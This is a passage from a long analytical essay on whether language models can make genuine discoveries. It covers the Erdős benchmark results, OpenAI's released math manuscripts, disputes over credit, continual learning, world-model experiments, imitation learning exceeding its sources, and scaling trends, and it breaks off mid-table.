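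Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, set up a test that counts failures. As Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. He chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Fifty already had formal statements in a public library. Epoch's software wrote formal statements for the other 18, and Bloom checked that these matched the original problems.

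A model then had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It had a single attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and an offline collection of papers instead of internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

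| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved none of the other conjectures in 172 attempts, so its success depended mostly on which problem it was given, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Nearly all of that money went on failed attempts, which Lean rejected without a mathematician having to check them.

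Lean also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from the Lean library. A model could therefore find a valid proof and still fail Epoch's test.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

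### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems. If each family settles one problem, about 9% of them led to a published solution. This isn't quite a success rate, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI hasn't released a list of the problems its model failed to solve.

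It is also unclear who thought of the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

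OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat this as unverified until they can replicate it with a released model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names the results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture as exceptions to the usual procedure. People edited the zeta manuscript to make it more readable.

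At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%, came with a proof that a computer could check. In late November, Infobae put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. The logic of results with such proofs is in little doubt, but mathematicians still have to check the formal statements and judge whether the results matter, as SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of the ten August results.

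People have to check the remaining proofs by reading them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but nobody could have read most of the 722 in a day, so the final figure may be much higher. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

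An earlier test shows why a company's own confidence is a poor filter for proofs without a Lean version. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After experts commented, the company considered at least five of the ten proofs likely to be correct but had to give up on one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

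Some of the October manuscripts are hard for people to check. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". The colleague's difficulty and the model's answer don't show that the results are wrong.

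The overlap with Epoch's list is better evidence, because Bloom fixed the list in August and couldn't have picked problems to suit the October model. Models have therefore discovered things, in the sense that they have established truths nobody had written down. Where the proof is in Lean, no person sorted valid arguments from invalid ones, which contradicts premise 4 of the sceptics' argument.

### Whose idea it was

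Lean can't show where an idea came from. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. But people chose the problem. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on the million-dollar problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

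A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system beside a pattern of DNA repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the microbial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic wrote that Claude had received "only high-level direction from our scientists".

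Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates. These were narrowed to the 20 most compelling, or 0.6%, and one agent noticed the repeats. So people chose the class of enzyme, and the agents seem to have decided which examples were interesting.

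No software can verify what an enzyme does the way Lean verifies a proof. Anthropic's researchers haven't determined the function of the sequences, and the work hasn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and noted that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that work, and he said his team had been sharing its research with the model, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic disputes his account.

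If Claude picked up the finding from the Copenhagen group, it was passing on knowledge, as Gopnik says language models do. If it found the repeats by searching the DNA data, it made the discovery independently, though the Copenhagen group may have made it first. A match between the two findings doesn't show which happened, because two groups searching the same sequences could easily notice the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart would require records of what Claude had seen in training and during the search.

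### Research without an automatic evaluator

In mathematics, a model can use Lean to detect a failed attempt, but a poorly chosen research question or an uninformative experiment doesn't produce an error message. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the results.

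The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers, and few people could judge progress on these questions better than the authors. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, so the result may be out of date.

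AI companies have published figures on how much of this work their own models do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents must therefore have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length on their own.

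Anthropic published a different measure the same month, an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" here means working at a level that Anthropic labels AL4, under human supervision, so the word suggests more independence than the definition does. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Models can share blind spots, as NVIDIA's proof checkers did, so the 26% is hard to interpret without an independent audit. The increase is more informative than the 26% itself, if the ratings used the same standard in both months.

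### Belief ahead of the data

Some critics think none of this addresses what makes research hard. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that discovery often starts from a belief that the existing data don't support. Their best-known example is powered flight. Around 1900, many attempts had failed and prominent scientists had argued that a heavier-than-air machine would never be practical, so anyone who followed the available evidence would have given up.

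The Wright brothers instead asked what would have to be true for flight to work. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments that produced new evidence, including tests of wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built. They flew in December 1903. According to Felin and Holweg, a language model trained on the text of the time would have repeated the doubters' view, because it learns from what people have already written.

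Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related complaint in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*. He feared that the industry would end up with "yes-men on servers". He thinks developers are producing models that, like excellent students, are good at answering other people's questions, whereas a scientist like Einstein asks questions nobody else has thought of and doubts what everyone else takes for granted.

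Krestnikov's small models followed the majority when most of their training text contained the same false rule, as Felin and Holweg would expect. But the mathematical results don't fit this pattern. Astra disproved two of the conjectures on Bloom's list, and mathematicians said that experts had expected the opposite of some of the October results. Looking for a counterexample doesn't require believing that the conjecture is false, and Lean's check of a proof doesn't depend on how popular the proof is.

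The Wrights' problem was different because testing an aeroplane was slow, expensive and dangerous. Epoch could afford nearly 180 failed attempts at an average cost of about $1,200, but nobody could have tested aeroplanes that way. The harder it is to run each test, the more it matters to have a good idea of what to test. In the enzyme search, that idea came partly from Anthropic's biologists, who chose the class of enzyme. In the two NeurIPS projects, the agents had to find a promising approach themselves and failed.

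The flight example also leaves out people who believed ahead of the data and were wrong, such as the many inventors of perpetual motion machines. They had as much conviction as the Wrights but no design that could pass a test. The Wrights used a wind tunnel to discard bad wings before anyone had to fly with them. In the terms of program search, they built their own evaluator. People wrote the evaluators for FunSearch and usually do for AlphaEvolve, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Relying on people to design the tests is a narrower limitation than the one Felin and Holweg describe, but it matters in any field where nobody has yet worked out how to test an idea.

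Wolf's complaint has held up better. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's August results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. It credited the model with superhuman patience for assembling existing pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was kinder and called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians also combine existing ideas, so the result isn't inferior to ordinary human work on that account, but it isn't what Wolf was asking for. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, similarly warned that the companies' use of open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

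The best evidence against Wolf would be confirmation that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems. Even that might not be enough, since it is much easier to think of a narrow question about familiar objects than one that changes a field. OpenAI has not published the prompts, which could show how much of the choice of problems was the model's.

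## Whether imitating human text sets an upper limit

Wolf criticised the models that companies had built so far. Other critics argue that any system that learns by imitating people must stop improving at some point, however well its developers build it. If they are right, premise 5 of the sceptics' argument follows from the training method itself, and rising test scores do not refute it.

### Copying a learner with frozen weights

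Steven Byrnes, the sceptic who regretted the word "plateau", made one such argument in March 2026, using the example of a deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error in 2013. It started with random weights and had no expert to copy. As it played, an update rule kept changing its weights to improve its later moves.

Suppose a transformer is trained to predict a Q-network's next move, using the record of that network learning the game Breakout over a million updates. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights, as they do with a language model before release, and let it play by outputting one predicted move after another. Byrnes doubts that the transformer could reproduce the Q-network's learning. The Q-network stored what it learned by changing its weights, but the transformer's weights are frozen, so it has only its activations, the temporary values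 it computes from its input.

He thinks the same applies to people. A language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate the change during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

An ideal predictor wouldn't have this problem. Solomonoff induction, a method that no real computer can run, treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the data. One candidate is the Q-network with its update rule, so with enough data the method would converge on it and keep improving as the network does. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and converges on the closest match. Byrnes expects that match to be a poor copy,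 even if the model can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning first. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a learner will know after millions of updates is to run the updates. A system that does so is running the same learning algorithm rather than imitating the learner.

Byrnes takes up the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses for future AI. He imagines sealing the data centre for 100 years with only a virtual world inside. Human geniuses would come out with whole new sciences and schools of philosophy, and Byrnes asks whether language models could do the same. He suggests a test: put a textbook from a completely unfamiliar field into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), leave its weights unchanged, and see whether it can understand, criticize and extend the field. His answer is "absolutely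 not", though he allows that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute.

Much of the argument depends on this answer, which is a judgement, not an experimental result. To build a new science, a frozen model needs some way of accumulating knowledge, but it doesn't have to copy the way a brain learns. Written notes might be enough. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether somebody could build a continual-learning system out of one.

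### Other ways to keep learning

One reply is that models already learn from their context, as OpenAI demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, several models now have context windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. An agent can also store notes in a database and read them later. One of Byrnes's readers gave the example of an agent that records his favourite colour, and argued that such a database could in principle hold the contents of 1,000 textbooks that nobody has written yet.

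Byrnes answers that storing information isn't the same as building knowledge. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years of learning in between, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. The GPT comparison is less convincing, because GPT-2 would have understood little of the notes, whereas a model that already has expert knowledge of neighbouring fields could make better use of them. Byrnes also cites 2022 research in which in-context learning imitated a few steps of weight updates, which is far short of millions of steps.

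Another approach is to train the model on new material after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new changes the weights that store what it learned earlier. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small number of additional ones. *Transformer* compares the additional weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for small changes but would never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

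*Doc-to-LoRA* (February 2026) makes this much faster. As another reader explained to Byrnes, the method uses a second network trained to predict the result of fine-tuning. This network can produce the extra weights almost at once, without a separate training run for each update. Byrnes called the idea cool but said it didn't count as "real" continual learning, by which he means that a system acquires new ways of thinking, keeps building on them without an obvious limit, and works out things that nobody has shown it. Moving a document into the weights doesn't by itself achieve the last of these, since somebody has to write the document first.

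Google has tried changing the model's design. Its Titans architecture adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that it was enough.

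The most conventional option is to keep training: a company can collect what its models have learned in use, filter it, mix it with older data to limit forgetting, and train the next version on the result. When a reader suggested a loop like this, Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the code that assembles the data and runs the training, not from imitation. That is a fair description, but it means his argument applies to a model that is never trained again, not to a system like this.

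Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) isn't imitation either, because it changes a model's weights according to which of its attempts succeeded. In Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles, it produced solutions that nobody had demonstrated. But this training usually ends before the model is released.

In a sealed data centre, models with Lean could plausibly keep proving theorems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. It is much less clear what they would train on in philosophy, or in a science whose experiments they couldn't run. Nobody has tested such a setup for anything close to the 100 years in Byrnes's thought experiment.

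### Predicting text and predicting the world

Sutton says that language models are limited because they learn to predict what a person would say, not what would happen. But what people write depends partly on what happened, so a model of the events could help predict the text. Researchers have looked for such models using small worlds whose rules they know completely.

In 2022 a team trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. According to Transformer, the model's internal activity came to represent the board, which was not described in the move lists, and the model used this representation to choose its moves.

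Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a larger world, the streets of Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi trips into sequences of an origin, a destination and a list of turns (north, north-east and so on), and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model trained on shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes, and a third on random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. On new trips, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

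Legal moves can be weak evidence that a program tracks the board, though. If Connect Four were played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board was full, a program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few columns would be full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter definition. Let $q(s)$ be the situation after a route $s$, meaning the current intersection and the destination. Let $L(q)$ be the set of all legal continuations from situation $q$, and $L_m(s)$ the set of continuations that the model treats as reasonably likely. The model has recovered the map if

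$$L_m(s) = L\big(q(s)\big) \quad \text{for every route } s$$

If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. The random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1 on a test of this, and the other two models scored 0.10 or less.

When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because routes from the real map with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate reconstruction. The models also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other randomly chosen legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

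This became a standard example of a model that performs well without understanding its world. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To check that the model uses this information, they replaced the activity pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for a nearby one. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that would reach the goal from the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

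The impossible streets come from the model losing track of where the taxi is. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a fairly small space, and the pattern for the correct intersection is normally the strongest. But the test trips were much longer than the training trips, and that pattern weakened when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination. Another intersection's pattern could then be stronger, and the model would output a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for allowing the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So losing track of the taxi explains a good part of the failure, though not necessarily all of it.

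The other two models are different. The first three columns below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same continuations after equivalent routes (0 to 1) | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified reliably from internal activity | Streets recovered from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
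| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Varied shortest | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

The models trained only on efficient routes had poor maps by every measure except whether their next turn was legal. Othello models showed the same pattern. A model trained on championship games usually failed to recognize that two openings had led to the same board, and it failed when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. A model trained on randomly generated games had neither problem. The amount of training data may explain some of the difference between the taxi models, since the random-walk model trained on 91 million routes. But the second model trained on 31 million, about ten times as many as the first, and its map was no better overall.

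This ought to worry people who expect a world model to emerge from human text, because human text is more like the efficient routes. People write mostly about what they did on purpose and what worked, and seldom about what would have happened if they had tried something else. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model that tries things and fails produces its own examples of what doesn't work.

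Developers can also change the training rule. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second task, predicting the model's own next internal state as well as the next token. This resembles LeCun's proposal to predict abstract states instead of words or pixels. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on random walks, the share of streets they could recover rose from 82% to 95% with the extra task. However, the better map barely changed the success rate on trips with detours (77.5% and 78.5%).

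The Othello and taxi experiments don't fully answer Sutton's argument, because their data records every move, so the next move in the text is also the next thing that happens. Ordinary text leaves a lot out. A person can learn to drive in about 50 hours of practice, as the writer of Transformer's overview did, while a language model trained on every book about driving still can't drive. The two experiments show that predicting a sequence can teach a model about the world behind it, if the sequence covers that world well enough. How well human writing covers the physical world is an open question. Agents depend less on that coverage, at least in software, because they also receive the results of their actions.

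### Outplaying the players it learned from

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them, contrary to a common intuition. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small transformers to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. When the models played against the chess engine Stockfish, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, so the first was about 500 points stronger than the best players it imitated. The third didn't surpass its players.

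The first two models improved only when they played at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model favour its most probable outputs. If $p(y)$ is the probability of move $y$, then at temperature $\tau$ it becomes

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and the model copies the mixture of players as it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a copy can't beat the best of them. If $k$ players contribute equally, and player $i$'s moves are worth $R_i$ on average, the copy's moves are worth

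$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\leq\; \max_i R_i$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member.

Lowering the temperature makes the model's choice something like a majority vote among the players it imitates. Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in a difficult position, and the others split evenly among 12 blunders, at 5% each. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and near zero almost always, because no single blunder is as popular as the right move. The model plays better than a typical player because players agree on good moves more than they agree on mistakes.

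A low temperature removes errors that people make independently, but it makes shared errors more common. If 40% of players choose the right move and the other 60% all fall into the same trap, a model that imitates them picks the right move only 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost never at temperatures near zero. It then plays worse than the people it learned from. Krestnikov found much the same with consistent false rules in mathematics.

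The results fit this explanation. For the model trained on the weakest players, a temperature near zero raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average but by more than five in some positions, as expected if the vote mainly prevents blunders at critical moments. The model that didn't improve was trained on players whose moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left less for a vote to correct. A player rated 1000 may be like one rated 1500 who makes more random slips, but a player rated 2000 knows things that one rated 1500 doesn't, and voting can't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their work is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

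In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained a model on what simulated experts wrote about a fictional set of facts. They first tested the majority vote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

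Real non-experts often share misconceptions, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that copies the mixture is also right 60% of the time. But if each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model is right $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$ of the time on both. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

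$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the chance that a text about $x$ came from $a$. In plain terms, whoever knows more about a question has to write more about it, on average. This would explain how a chatbot can know more law than a doctor and more medicine than a lawyer without any vote.

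A model can also combine facts that different experts know. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could. The August proof in which Astra combined ideas from earlier papers looks like a sophisticated case of this.

A predictor can exceed all of its sources, but in these experiments it did so by correcting, selecting and combining what those sources collectively knew. To go further, a model seems to need information from outside human text, such as the results of its own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself without any human games, beat Stockfish in 2017, while the best of these imitators played at about the level of Stockfish's easiest setting.

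### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

The most ambitious argument for a limit is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no method of learning from data can feasibly produce human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

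Her target is modest. She must find a program $A$, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour in a situation $s$ is human-like slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr_s\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

Here $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those that would be human-like in situation $s$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If ten out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

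The proof then shows that such a method would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, you receive examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to work out which is true. With Dr. Ingenia's method, you could train on the examples and see whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. But on assumptions that most computer scientists accept, the problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it becomes infeasible as the strings get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method can't exist.

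Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the last step of the proof switches to a different problem. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on data about human behaviour, whereas solving the hard problem requires one that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate, including data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on other data. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it never specifies what human behaviour is like.

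To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

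Human behaviour, like images, is highly structured. For example, people obey the grammar of their language and the rules of chess. A method that makes the right assumptions about the structure of its data, as image-recognition networks do, can learn efficiently where a blind search would fail. Defenders of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that this is far from obvious, because people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier.

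His objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands, but it doesn't show that learning from human data will work. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite claim and accepts that nobody may ever find a method with the right assumptions. A repaired proof would also apply only to the task of behaving like a person, and AlphaZero didn't have to play like a person to become better at chess.

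## Whether progress has levelled off

Nobody has proved that learning from human data must stop short of general intelligence, or that it won't. We therefore have to rely on evidence of what happened as companies spent more on their models. How to interpret that evidence depends on what the companies were scaling and what the tests measured.

### What a scaling law predicts

The case for larger models began with a regularity in pretraining. When developers use more computing power, and divide it sensibly between a larger model and more text, the prediction loss falls along a smooth curve. A common form of this scaling law is

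$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computing the developers used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate the constants $a$ and $b$ from smaller training runs. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the computing then cuts the reducible part of the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and slower improvement doesn't show that it has broken down.

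The law describes the average loss per token, which is a poor guide to any particular ability. For example, suppose only the answer is hard to predict in a worked solution of 1,000 tokens. If further training raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by $\ln 9 / 1000$, or about 0.002. The model now usually gets the answer right instead of wrong, but slightly better predictions of punctuation could have lowered the loss by the same amount.

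Benchmark scores seem to rise with pretraining compute to some extent. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow examines eight Llama 3 models, with between one billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, differences in compute probably explain most of the differences in the models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, improved on it by at least as much as the Llama trend predicted. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against the claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models by early 2025.

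### What developers now scale

GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, data analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training.

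GPT-5 probably still cost more to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, which aren't included in figures for the final training run.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137.6 and GPT-5 a score of 150, a gain of 12.4 points in less than six months. The 11.4-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took nearly two years and ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-5 gained more with a smaller training run, so more next-token prediction can't be the main reason for its improvement.

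Besides pretraining, developers now scale up reinforcement learning, the tools and software around a model, and the computation it does while answering. They also keep finding better training methods that reach the same capability with less computation. These inputs usually grow together, but a few comparisons separate their effects.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. Since the two share the same pretraining, the 6.6-point gain must come from post-training, including the longer reasoning that R1 learned to write before it answers.

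A language model's test scores can rise without further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6% on a set of unfamiliar computer games at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because thinking more about each move let the model finish in fewer moves. At maximum effort, different surrounding software raised the score to 98.6%.

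If "the same training" means text prediction alone, recent progress is little evidence for or against premise 5 of the sceptics' argument. A sceptic could even count it as support, because companies turned to other methods when larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. But companies are applying those methods to language models, so the progress is evidence against a sceptic who expected these models to stop improving.

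### The general trend since 2023

The index works by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. The expected score is roughly

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that probes use to turn a number into a probability, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, Epoch can compare models that never took the same easy or hard tests.

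The scale is arbitrary. As Globaia explains beside its chart, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

| Release | Leading model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
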